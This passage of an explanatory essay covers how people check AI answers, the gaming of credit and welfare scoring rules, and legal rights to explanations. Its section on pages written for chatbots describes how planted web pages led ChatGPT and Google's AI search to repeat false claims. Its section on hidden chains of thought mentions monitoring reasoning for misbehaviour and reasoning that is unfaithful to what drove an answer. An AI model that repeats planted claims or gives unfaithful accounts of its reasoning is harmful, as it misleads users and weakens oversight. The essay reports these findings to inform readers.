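where c is the time the check takes, p is the probability that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the mistake, and L is the time the mistake would cost. Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, a mistake would cost 20 minutes, and the check always catches it. Then checking is worth at most 0.1 × 1 × 20 = 2 minutes. A highlighted passage that takes 20 seconds to read is well within the limit. A 40-page report, at two minutes a page, takes 80 minutes, which is forty times too long. Someone who doesn't open the report may be making a sensible choice.

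The calculation assumes that fixing a mistake takes no time, that the user learns nothing else of value from checking, and that nobody else suffers if the user is wrong. If the check catches only half of all mistakes, the limit falls to one minute. The user also has to know how likely a mistake is. If a fluent reply leads them to think the risk is 1% when it is really 10%, they will spend no more than 12 seconds on a check that is worth up to two minutes.

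For the man with back pain, a mistake could lose him much more than 20 minutes. If there were a 1% chance that bad advice would put him in hospital for a week, he could justify spending about 100 minutes checking it, and a call to a pharmacist takes far less.

### Evidence one click away

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, observed what people do when checking takes almost no effort. Their 208 participants each judged an AI fact-checker's output on eight claims, for example that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The screen showed the AI's verdict (true or false), its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that each opened the text of a document the AI had used. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

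The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. The first read an explanation of the verdict, with quotations from the documents. The second read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which showed where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim or with each other. The third saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage.

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
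|---|---|---|---|
| People who opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Decisions in which people said they used the evidence | 68% | 71% | 65% |
| Decisions in which people said they used the explanation | 34% | 61% | 59% |
| Correct verdicts accepted | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 36% | 39% | 32% |

Only three of the 208 participants never opened a document. Participants named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else on the screen, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether it was certain or not. But in the group that read about uncertainty, participants named the evidence more often than the explanation by a margin small enough to be due to chance.

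People who had an explanation opened less of the evidence. The researchers think the explanation, alone or with one document, often gave them enough to decide. These people didn't accept significantly more wrong verdicts, which is reassuring because many earlier explanations led people to accept more of them. Warren and colleagues suggest that flaws are easier to spot in explanations that quote the evidence. One participant reported finding errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations.

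Every group could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how many wrong verdicts people would have accepted without them. The task also encouraged checking. In an earlier version, people concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI, which is partly why the researchers added the time limit.

The researchers also hid the names of the sources, so that participants wouldn't judge a document by its publisher, and told them to treat every document as reasonably reliable. Many disliked this. Some tried to guess a text's source from its style, and took statistics as a sign of quality even though they couldn't know who had compiled them. Outside the experiment, a reader who sees the name of a hospital or a newspaper may decide to trust the text without opening it, so hiding the names may have made people read more.

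### When the evidence is a link

Most chatbots provide links instead, and people open them much less often. Kim and colleagues asked 308 American adults eight hard factual questions, each with a reply from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some replies included an explanation, some had three links to real, relevant pages, and others had both or neither.

| Theta's reply | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
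|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| With an explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With links | 73% | 68% |
| With both | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Links made them accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Yet people clicked on a link in only 22% to 28% of cases, depending on the type of reply, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on any. When the system gave a wrong answer with links, people who clicked ended up with the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so some of this gap may reflect differences between the two groups.

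People also open sources more often when somebody is watching. In a smaller study for the same paper, 16 people thought aloud in front of a researcher while they used ChatGPT, and they opened sources 64% of the time.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) recorded the mouse movements of 12 students who used nine AI systems and had to judge whether the answers were accurate. On every system, students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references. They were most active on ChatGPT, where they hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Twelve students are too few to rank the systems, but the result agrees with Kim's. The students were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from systems with poor references.

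Links can make an answer more believable even if nobody follows them. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people recruited through a London university use the Copilot chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser. One task was to find the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient. The presence of citations was enough for most participants, and one said of opening them, "I don't want to spend more time on it".

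Another participant asked Copilot about the drawbacks of thyme and assumed one citation was reliable because it seemed to come from the health service. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, the participant found that it advertised a course on talking to people in distress. The course has "thyme" in its name, and Copilot had presumably matched the word. She still thought the medical claim was correct because it sounded logical, though she began to have doubts.

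All three studies took place in sessions set up by researchers, so none of them shows how often people click outside a study. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users in May 2025. Only 39 said they never verified a chatbot's answers, and 14 said they always did. The low click rates don't prove that the other respondents were exaggerating, because the most common method they reported was looking for more information elsewhere online, which a count of citation clicks would miss.

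But a second source may not provide an independent check. Many Copilot users said they would check an answer with a search engine, but Copilot had based its answers on a Bing search, so they might find the same page again and mistake it for confirmation.

### Designs that make checking cheaper

If checking takes too much effort, a chatbot could show the relevant passage next to its claim. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared this with two alternatives. Participants judged whether an AI had correctly extracted facts from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% were wrong. Some participants had the whole article, some had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and some had a language model's explanation of the answer.

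People with the three paragraphs were faster than those with the whole article and about as accurate. People with the explanation were also fast, but they missed more errors. The researchers had instructed the language model to justify the answer, which put the explanation at a disadvantage, though the model sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. Chatbots that defend their answers when users ask for reasons could have a similar effect.

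The software picks passages that resemble the answer, so it may leave out one that contradicts or limits that answer. This weakness is harder to see with short factual questions. A passage stating that healthy adults can take ibuprofen would match a reply that ibuprofen is safe, and the man would have no reason to look for the warning about lisinopril further down the page. For more complex questions, Irons and colleagues think that showing users the whole document may lead to more accurate judgements.

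The DeepMind team reached a similar conclusion after trying ten kinds of assistance for its human raters. Showing the AI's explanations, verdicts and confidence led raters to rely on it too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped them when the AI was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when raters had this help on the sentences the AI was unsure about. But as the raters gained practice, the quotations stopped helping and the more leading kinds of assistance became harmful. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers have to keep adjusting the help they give.

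Companies could also tell users when an answer needs checking. The uncertainty explanations in *Show me the evidence* were meant to do this, but they didn't significantly reduce the number of wrong verdicts people accepted, and some readers found them confusing. A simpler option is a label such as "high confidence" or "85%". Warren, Eser and colleagues tested several such labels, along with source icons, on 5,151 people. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot reply about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5.

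Correct replies scored 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63, although the wrong medical reply gave a starting dose five times too high. Among people who saw a confidence label, replies labeled high confidence scored 3.77 and those labeled low confidence 3.62. The researchers had assigned these labels regardless of whether the reply was correct, yet the labels affected scores about as much as actual correctness did. Both effects were small. Participants couldn't click on anything, so the experiment measured their first impressions, not whether they would check the replies.

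In interviews for the same paper, eight chatbot users disagreed about what "85% confident" means. Some took it as the chance that the answer is right and others as the share of the answer that is right. One believed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, so a label that was supposed to prompt her to check would lead her not to. The interviewees liked quoted excerpts from a source, because these show exactly which text the answer relies on and take less effort to check.

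### Answers that check themselves

People can check some answers without an explanation or a source. Fermat's Last Theorem, proved in the 1990s, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof of such a statement in a formal language, and a computer can then check the proof.

A checking program tests whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of who or what found the step or whether they could explain how. People still have to trust the program and confirm that the statement it checked is Fermat's theorem, but that is far less work than reading the proof. Fok and Weld compare their maze to problems of this kind, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check.

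Most everyday answers are different. Fok and Weld borrow a list of conditions from psychologists for convincing someone that a solution is correct. Both people must accept the same rules, they must have enough information to settle the question, and the listener must know enough to recognise a right answer. The man's question meets none of these conditions fully. "Avoid regular use" has no exact meaning, the chatbot knows nothing about his kidneys, and he isn't a pharmacist. He can confirm from the leaflet that the two drugs interact, but nobody can prove in advance what one tablet will do to him.

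Lending has the same problem. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI makes the same prediction, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. A loan officer could not have told from the files which borrower would default, so no explanation of the prediction could have verified it. The woman can still compare the income in her file with her payslip, which takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of the model.

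## Disclosure that can be gamed or copied

An applicant who knows exactly how a bank scores people can look for mistakes in her file and plan how to qualify next time. She could also use the knowledge to cheat, and banks and public agencies often give this as their reason for keeping their rules secret.

Gaming a system means changing the thing it measures to get a better result, without changing the quality that the measure stands for. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that wants to admit promising students. Studies have found that students from homes with many books do better, so the school could count the books. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The count then becomes a less reliable sign of a promising student.

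### When faking pays

Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the decision maker moves first by publishing a rule. Each applicant then chooses whether to alter her file. If x is her real file, she picks the file y that makes

f(y) − c(x, y)

as large as possible, where f(y) is what the result for file y is worth to her and c(x, y) is the cost of getting from x to y. She therefore alters her file only if the better result is worth more than the alteration costs.

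The second bank in the earlier example has a pass mark of 52. Suppose that people who truly score above 52 usually repay and the others usually don't. Approval is worth 1 to every applicant, and each point costs 0.1 to fake. Faking ten points would cost as much as approval is worth, so anyone less than ten points short gains by faking. The bank then approves everyone with a true score above 42.

It can fix this by raising the mark to 62.

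| True score | Pass mark 52 | Pass mark 62 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Refused | Refused |
| 45 | Fakes 7 points for 0.7 and passes | Refused, because 17 points would cost 1.7 |
| 55 | Passes | Fakes 7 points for 0.7 and passes |
| 65 | Passes | Passes |

With the higher mark, the bank again approves only people who truly score above 52. But the applicant with 55 points, who deserved a loan all along, now has to spend 0.7 on faking a higher score to get one. If she is too honest to do that, the bank refuses her.

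The fix also assumes that faking costs everyone the same. Suppose it costs some people 0.05 a point and others 0.2. No single pass mark is then right for both groups, because the first can fake almost 20 points and the second almost 5. With a pass mark of 62, the bank would approve someone in the first group with a true score of 45 and refuse someone in the second with a true score of 55.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a computer can quickly find a nearly optimal rule if the costs have a simple form, such as when each point has a fixed price. For costs in general, the problem is NP-hard. They tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where spammers lose money if they remove the links that give them away. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier even with only a little gaming and somewhat wrong cost estimates.

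They accept that some rules may work well only if kept secret, but they don't consider secrecy a robust solution. Rules leak, and outsiders can often work out much about them from the results.

### Cheating or getting better

In this game, the bank tries to judge the file each applicant had before she changed anything, so every change counts as a distortion. That is too harsh on someone who spends two years saving. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate gaming from improvement by asking what the change causes. If it raises only the prediction, it is gaming. If it also raises the quality that the prediction is about, it is improvement. For a whole population, they define

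improvement = average true quality after people respond to the rule − average true quality before

and say that a rule encourages improvement if this number is above zero.

Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and add to. Once the company discloses this, applicants start contributing. That makes them more skilled if contributing improves people's programming, but not if good programmers merely happen to contribute more. The company's records could look identical in both cases, since skill and contributions would go together.

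A bank's letter can also lead an applicant either to improve her finances or to game the system. The 32-year-old whose bank told her to raise her balance to $14,000 could save the money, which would help her keep up her repayments if she lost her job. Or she could borrow $10,000 from her brother for a week, and the bank would see the same balance. Which option the letter encourages depends partly on how difficult or expensive each would be for her.

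Even a measure with no effect of its own can encourage improvement if improving is the easiest way to raise it. An exam mark doesn't make anyone knowledgeable, but publishing the syllabus will lead people to learn if studying is the easiest way to get a better mark. If someone starts selling the answers, the same exam will encourage cheating. Miller and colleagues show how such a measure can encourage improvement with a small mathematical model, in which people improve because working on both the real quality and its outward sign is easier than faking the sign alone.

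They also prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as finding out which facts cause which. Intuition is a poor guide to causes. For example, they cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't make them more productive, though it sounds as if it should. A credit model can predict repayment from facts that correlate with it, without identifying why they do. So a bank that refuses to publish its rule because people would game it is making a causal claim that its model can't support.

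### Is the threat exaggerated?

In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) take gaming seriously but don't treat it as always wrong. They describe people who strap a fitness tracker to the dog, or buy carrots they don't eat, to seem healthier to an insurer. Some drug couriers add extra keys to the ring of a borrowed car because police treat a single key as suspicious. Designers can respond by collecting more data, making the model more complicated, changing it often, relying on facts that people can't easily alter, or keeping the model secret. Credit scoring companies keep their models secret partly to prevent gaming.

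Both sides spend time and money on these moves, and gaming usually makes decisions less accurate. Gaming also gives people some control over how others judge them, which Bambauer and Zarsky count as a benefit. Rich and well-educated people are generally better able to learn and use the rules. They are also less likely to be called cheats for it. For example, a teenager who takes a test preparation course is gaming a university's admissions, but few people would object.

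Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, reply that decision makers invoke gaming far too broadly. Disclosure does harm only if all of these conditions hold. The measure must be only loosely tied to what the decision maker wants to know. People must be able to change it, and the better result must be worth the effort or expense. They must learn enough from the disclosure to know which changes will help, and a complicated model may require several changes in combination. Finally, the change must not make them more deserving of the better result.

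Many disclosures fail at least one of these conditions. If an employer says it prefers tall people for stacking shelves, applicants can't make themselves taller, but a short applicant could point out that she is quicker at the lower shelves. Disclosing other factors reveals nothing new because they are obviously relevant. Everyone who applies for a loan, for example, expects the bank to look at income. Cofone and Strandburg add that fooling a model can correct its mistakes, as when a job applicant changes her name on a form to avoid a bias the model learned from past hiring.

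The two papers disagree about whether one very common case is gaming. Bambauer and Zarsky say it is gaming when people who hope to buy a house start using credit cards and paying them off, because this doesn't make them more responsible borrowers. Cofone and Strandburg describe someone who pays her debts on time after learning that this raises her score, and call the disclosure "a tutorial in good financial behaviour". By Miller and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether such people default less often afterwards, which neither paper measures.

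Cofone and Strandburg advise publishing the list of inputs but not their weights. This would protect the rule fairly well, but it leaves out much of what the applicant needs. She would learn that the age of her account matters, but not whether waiting three years would get her the loan. They also warn that decision makers have their own reasons for secrecy, such as hiding bias or poor design. They want closer scrutiny of the gaming argument when it comes from officials or from companies subject to discrimination law.

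### Two welfare agencies

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used the gaming argument in a case that took almost four years. In April 2022, Jake Hurfurt asked for its assessments of the data protection risks of profiling, machine learning and AI in its anti-fraud service. The DWP first refused, then released versions with parts blacked out. In *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal let it keep the remaining parts secret.

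The DWP estimated that fraud had cost £6.3 billion in a single year. It feared organised criminals more than individuals because organised criminals work faster and on a larger scale. The tribunal accepted as "a common sense conclusion" that criminals would use details of the department's methods to adapt, and compared them to a thief who chooses a street without cameras.

The public evidence for that conclusion was thin. The DWP gave two examples of large frauds, one worth £53.9 million. In both, criminals made false claims using stolen identities or fake documents, and in the larger case they tried again whenever the department turned them down. The tribunal noted that there was no suggestion in either case that the criminals had used knowledge of how the department processed data. It also heard evidence in private, which may have been stronger.

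Hurfurt didn't dispute that some details, such as those about cyber security, should stay secret, but he had to argue about the rest without seeing it. The tribunal read the documents in full and found the department's public account of its data use inadequate, which counted in favour of disclosure. But it also noted, on the other side, that staff examine every case the software flags, and that Britain's data protection regulator and the National Audit Office oversee the department. It found that most of the hidden text had little to do with AI or bias.

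Other disclosures about the DWP's software have been useful to the public. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis, which campaigners obtained under freedom of information rules, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in a system that vets benefit claims. The department said it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* describes a disclosure that helped the department. The campaign group learned that caseworkers don't see the risk score and receive a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases. It concluded that, as far as it could tell, the algorithm wasn't causing unfair investigations of disabled people.

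Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee called in April 2026 for departments to be "upfront and transparent" about machine learning.

France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, first took a position like the DWP's. An official answer to a question in the Assemblée nationale defended caution about disclosure as a way to stop ill-intentioned people from evading the checks. But in January 2026 the agency published the full code of its new model online. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains that anyone can now see the inputs, their weights and how the model combines them.

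The agency uses the model to find households it may have overpaid by more than €600 over six months. The model is a logistic regression with 17 inputs for periods before the agency began filling in income declarations in advance and 11 for later periods. If claimants gamed it, the agency could miss a lot of fraud, since Cnaf (2026) credits the model with detecting 26% of the fraud the agency finds. But most of the inputs are hard to fake without committing the fraud that the checks are meant to find. These include the claimant's income, whether a partner works, and whether a child over 19 lives at home.

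The newer part of the model takes into account how often, and by how much, claimants lower the income figures that the agency has filled in for them. If the agency discloses this, claimants who have been lowering their figures falsely may stop, which is what the agency wants. But honest claimants whose figures are too high may also be afraid to correct them, and would then lose money they are entitled to.

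Opponents of the model have already used the weights. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court filing by a digital rights group and its allies, argues that the model discriminates directly because some criteria linked to protected groups raise a household's score. This argument requires knowing the direction of each weight, which a list of inputs wouldn't have shown. Cnaf replies that it can't calculate benefits without these criteria. The opponents answer that using a fact to calculate a benefit is different from using it to choose whom to investigate.

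The filing also points out that Cnaf was still defending the secrecy of its code in court five days after publishing the new version. It had not released the older model, which was in use when the dispute began. In *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), La Quadrature du Net welcomes the publication but adds that "transparency alone is not enough".

The British and French agencies both fight benefit fraud, but they reached opposite conclusions about what they could safely publish. It is too early to say whether the French agency will regret publishing its model. Still, its decision makes it harder for other agencies to claim that publishing such a model is impossible.

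### What explanations give away, and what they can hide

A lender that keeps its rule secret can still reveal it through the reasons it gives. A letter that lists an applicant's points shows a few lines of the points table, and people who compare enough letters can piece together most of it. Each explanation of a complicated model also reveals something about how the model behaves, and a competitor who collected enough of them could build a rough copy. This is why Huang and Grote would let people test only a limited number of changes to their files.

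Explanations can also reveal private information about other people. Some systems explain a result by showing similar past cases. If the bank tells the woman that she resembles a borrower of her age in her town who defaulted after a divorce, she may know who that is. Removing the name doesn't help much when few people fit the description.

A provider can also choose an explanation that makes it look good. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) examines cases where the provider and the person asking want different things, such as a bank and an applicant it refused. The bank wants an accurate model and explanations that nobody can contest. The paper argues that a complex model has no uniquely correct post-hoc explanation, so the bank has wide latitude to choose one that suits it, even if it didn't design the model to deceive a particular explanation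 method.

The bank could hide the effect of age without lying. If it calculated a 61-year-old's factor scores by comparing her only with other people aged 61, her age would score zero however heavily the model penalised it. The letter would be accurate but useless to her if she suspected age discrimination. A regulator could stop the bank from choosing a new method for each complaint by fixing the method and the reference group in advance, but somebody would still have to decide which comparison is fair.

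### Pages written for chatbots to find

When a chatbot searches the web, people other than its provider can influence the answer and its sources. Someone who wants the chatbot to repeat a claim can publish pages containing that claim for its search to find.

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described getting AI systems to repeat a harmless lie. He published a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude did not. Hardly anyone else had written about the subject, so the page had no competition.

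Political propaganda is harder to measure. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their replies, and 56 of the 450 replies linked to the network's pages. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary users get such claims from chatbots. Later in 2025, researchers tested four chatbots for a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* and found much lower rates, with 5% of replies repeating disinformation and 8% referring to the network. They attributed most of these cases to a shortage of reliable pages on the subject rather than to successful manipulation.

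These results suggest that the risk is greatest for obscure questions. Many reliable pages discuss ibuprofen and lisinopril, so one planted page would probably have little effect on the man's answer. If he asked about a new food supplement, most of the pages a chatbot could find might come from the people selling it. The links would work and the pages would support every claim, so he would have to check who wrote them.

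### Why chatbots hide their reasoning

Many chatbots show a summary of their chain of thought and hide the original text. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it explained this choice by citing the user's experience, "competitive advantage", and the option of monitoring the text for signs of misbehaviour. The company didn't want to train the model to make the text presentable, because it wanted to keep the text useful for monitoring, and it didn't want to show users the unpolished version.

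Disclosure can threaten a developer's competitive advantage through distillation, in which developers train one model on text written by another. A chain of thought is especially useful for this because it contains the steps as well as the answer. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Some of the requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer. Anthropic had shown the full reasoning of an earlier model but switched to summaries for its Claude 4 models in 2025. It tells developers that this prevents misuse.

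The companies withhold the chain of thought mainly to protect their investment, not to prevent gaming. A man who read the whole chain of thought about his painkillers could not use it to cheat anyone, but he gets less of an explanation when the companies hide it.

If he sees only a summary of the reasoning, he loses a chance to notice what influenced the answer. In Young's experiment, planted hints appeared much more often in the reasoning than in the final answer. A summary could drop the remark about what his pharmacist said, and he wouldn't know. The summary is also another post-hoc explanation, usually written by a model from reasoning that may itself be unfaithful.

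The loss is greater for researchers like Young, who need the original text to test whether it is faithful, than for someone who only wants to know whether the advice is right and can check it with a pharmacist either way.

### Disclosing less without hiding everything

A lender or an agency that has good reason to fear gaming can still disclose a good deal. The main options protect different things.

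| Remedy | What the applicant gains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for her own result, without the full rule | She can correct errors and see what counted against her | The lender may choose flattering reasons, and many letters together can reveal the rule |
| A confidential audit | Someone independent can test the whole model for bias and mistakes | She has to trust the auditor and learns nothing about her own file |
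| Inputs that are hard to fake | The lender can safely publish more of the rule | She may not be able to change those inputs either |

Reasons for an individual decision give little help to organised fraudsters, unless the fraudsters can make many applications and compare the replies. The reasons help the applicant most if they include the data the bank used, because she can check her recorded income without knowing how much it affected the decision. She can't tell from these reasons whether the bank treats other people differently.

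An audit can examine a system without making its details public. The British tribunal worked somewhat like an audit, since its members read everything and questioned officials in private. During the hearing, the department agreed to release risk scores and other text it had withheld, so a confidential review can also lead to more public disclosure. But Hurfurt couldn't challenge evidence he wasn't allowed to hear. The model's owner may also insist on confidentiality to protect a trade secret rather than to prevent fraud.

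The most direct way to deal with gaming is to make inputs harder to fake. Cofone and Strandburg recommend using data that comes from third parties, such as income figures from an employer, or that the decision maker has verified. Suppose this raises the cost of faking a point at the second bank from 0.1 to 0.5. Faking is then worthwhile only for people less than two points short. The bank can publish its rule with a pass mark of 54 instead of 62, so the only honest applicants harmed by other people's cheating are those between 52 and 54.

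The method has a drawback, because the safest inputs are often ones that people can't change at all. Bambauer and Zarsky list education, employment and postcode among the facts that are difficult to alter. A model built on them would be very hard to game, but a refused applicant could read all of it and find nothing she could act on. Verified income and savings are better choices for a lender because they are difficult to fake but she can still improve them.

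## What the law entitles people to be told

When a lender refuses someone credit, her right to an explanation depends on where she lives, how the lender decided and, in Europe, sometimes on which company scored her. EU law lets people ask how an automated decision about them was made. US law makes lenders state their main reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer decided. Neither requires the lender to show that the applicant would have failed to repay.

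### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the court papers. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The refusal was puzzling because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post on the case.

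CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken this rule because it had neither given CK the information nor properly explained why it couldn't. But according to the law firm Bird & Bird's note *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)*, the authorities refused to enforce the judgment when she asked them to, on the grounds that the company had already told her enough, so she still didn't know how it had assessed her.

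CK went back to court, and the Vienna Administrative Court had to decide what the company must disclose. It drew up a minimum list that included the formula behind the score and the value she had received for each factor. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss case note, also discusses this list. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds national courts, what the GDPR required.

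In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in a case about automated credit assessment. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person assessed understand which of her data it used and how, and understand the decision well enough to challenge it.

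A company doesn't meet this standard by handing over the algorithm, because a layperson can't be expected to understand it. The court rejected a detailed description of every computational step for the same reason. The GDPR requires companies to give people concise, intelligible information, and a complete record of a calculation is usually neither.

The CJEU also suggested that a company could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The woman's bank could write that she scored 570 points, that it requires 600, and that she would have scored 650 without the missed phone bill. Like other counterfactual explanations, this describes a past decision and doesn't guarantee a future one. The court said only that this approach "could" be appropriate, so companies may choose another method.

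The words "actually applied" may matter more than the suggestion. A letter that gave the woman's debts as the reason, when they had earned her full marks, would be concise and easy to understand, but it would describe a principle that the bank didn't apply. On this reading, the law requires an explanation to be faithful to some degree as well as clear. The ruling doesn't set out how a court should test for faithfulness, and the research on factor scores suggests that such a test would be difficult to apply to a complicated model.

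Regulators can also punish a company that explains too little. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain why it had automatically rejected a man's credit card application. He had a good credit score and a regular high income, so he asked for the reason. The bank described its scoring procedure in general terms but wouldn't tell him what had counted against him.

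### Who decides what stays secret

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The law protects trade secrets because a company could lose its investment if competitors copied its work, not because people might game the system. A company may have a good case for secrecy, but it also has an interest in exaggerating that case.

The CJEU ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and makes the final decision. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at risk.

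American courts have been more willing to accept secrecy. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, although neither he nor the judge could see how COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending that Rudin criticises, had calculated his risk. The court reasoned that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. A lender that refuses a loan often can't give the borrower other grounds, because the score may be its only basis for the decision.

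European courts had also protected companies before the CJEU ruled. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reviews cases in which people asked for source code or the exact formula behind their score. The courts generally held that people don't need enough information to recalculate the score. An appeal court in Amsterdam required disclosure of only the overall weights of the factors, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. That is probably too little after CK's case, since overall weights don't show how a company used one person's data.

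Under the CJEU's procedure, the applicant still has to complain, wait for an authority or a court to examine the trade secret, and accept a decision about material she may never see. The ruling also didn't end CK's dispute, because the CJEU only interprets EU law and the Vienna court had to apply that interpretation to the case.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 15(1)(h) guarantees information about solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. This used to leave a gap in lending. A credit bureau could argue that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The bank could reply that an employee had made the decision, and that the bank didn't know how the bureau calculated the number.

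The CJEU narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. After a bank refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA gave her her score and explained roughly how its scoring worked, but didn't disclose the weights. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In such cases the bureau, which knows how the model works, owes the explanation.

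How strongly a lender relies on a score is a question of fact. If the lender refuses nearly everyone below 600 points, its loan officer adds little to the decision and the SCHUFA ruling probably applies. The ruling may not apply if the officer regularly approves people with 570 points after reading their files. An applicant can't easily tell which is true, since she sees only her own refusal.

### Three European rights

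Two newer EU laws also entitle people to explanations, and both can apply when a person makes the final decision. Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive applies as long as the credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems.

| Provision | What triggers it | What the person can ask for | Start date |
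|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | Meaningful information about the logic, its significance and the expected consequences | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her view, and a review | 20 November 2026, through national laws |
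| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a listed high-risk system, with serious effects that she considers harmful | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but see below |

For a refused borrower, the directive is the most useful of the three. She doesn't have to argue about whether the loan officer or the score made the decision, and she can ask the lender to look at her application again. However, the directive doesn't cover home loans secured by a mortgage, so a borrower whose bank used SCHUFA's separate mortgage score would have to rely on other rules.

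Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left this article unchanged, as the updated text on the European Commission's website, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, shows. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify such systems. For the systems that Article 86 covers, including credit scoring, those rules now start on 2 December 2027.

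The right to an explanation is therefore formally in force but probably covers few decisions yet. The EU postponed the classification rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. That is a better reason to delay detailed duties for developers than to delay an explanation to someone who has lost a job or a benefit.

Some people may have to wait beyond December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that systems already on the market can stay in use without new obligations as long as their design doesn't change significantly. A lender that keeps an old scoring system could therefore remain outside the AI Act for years. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

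Article 86 also applies only "to the extent" that other EU laws don't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring at all, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. This seems correct for ordinary consumer loans, but Article 86 could still help a borrower whose loan the directive doesn't cover.

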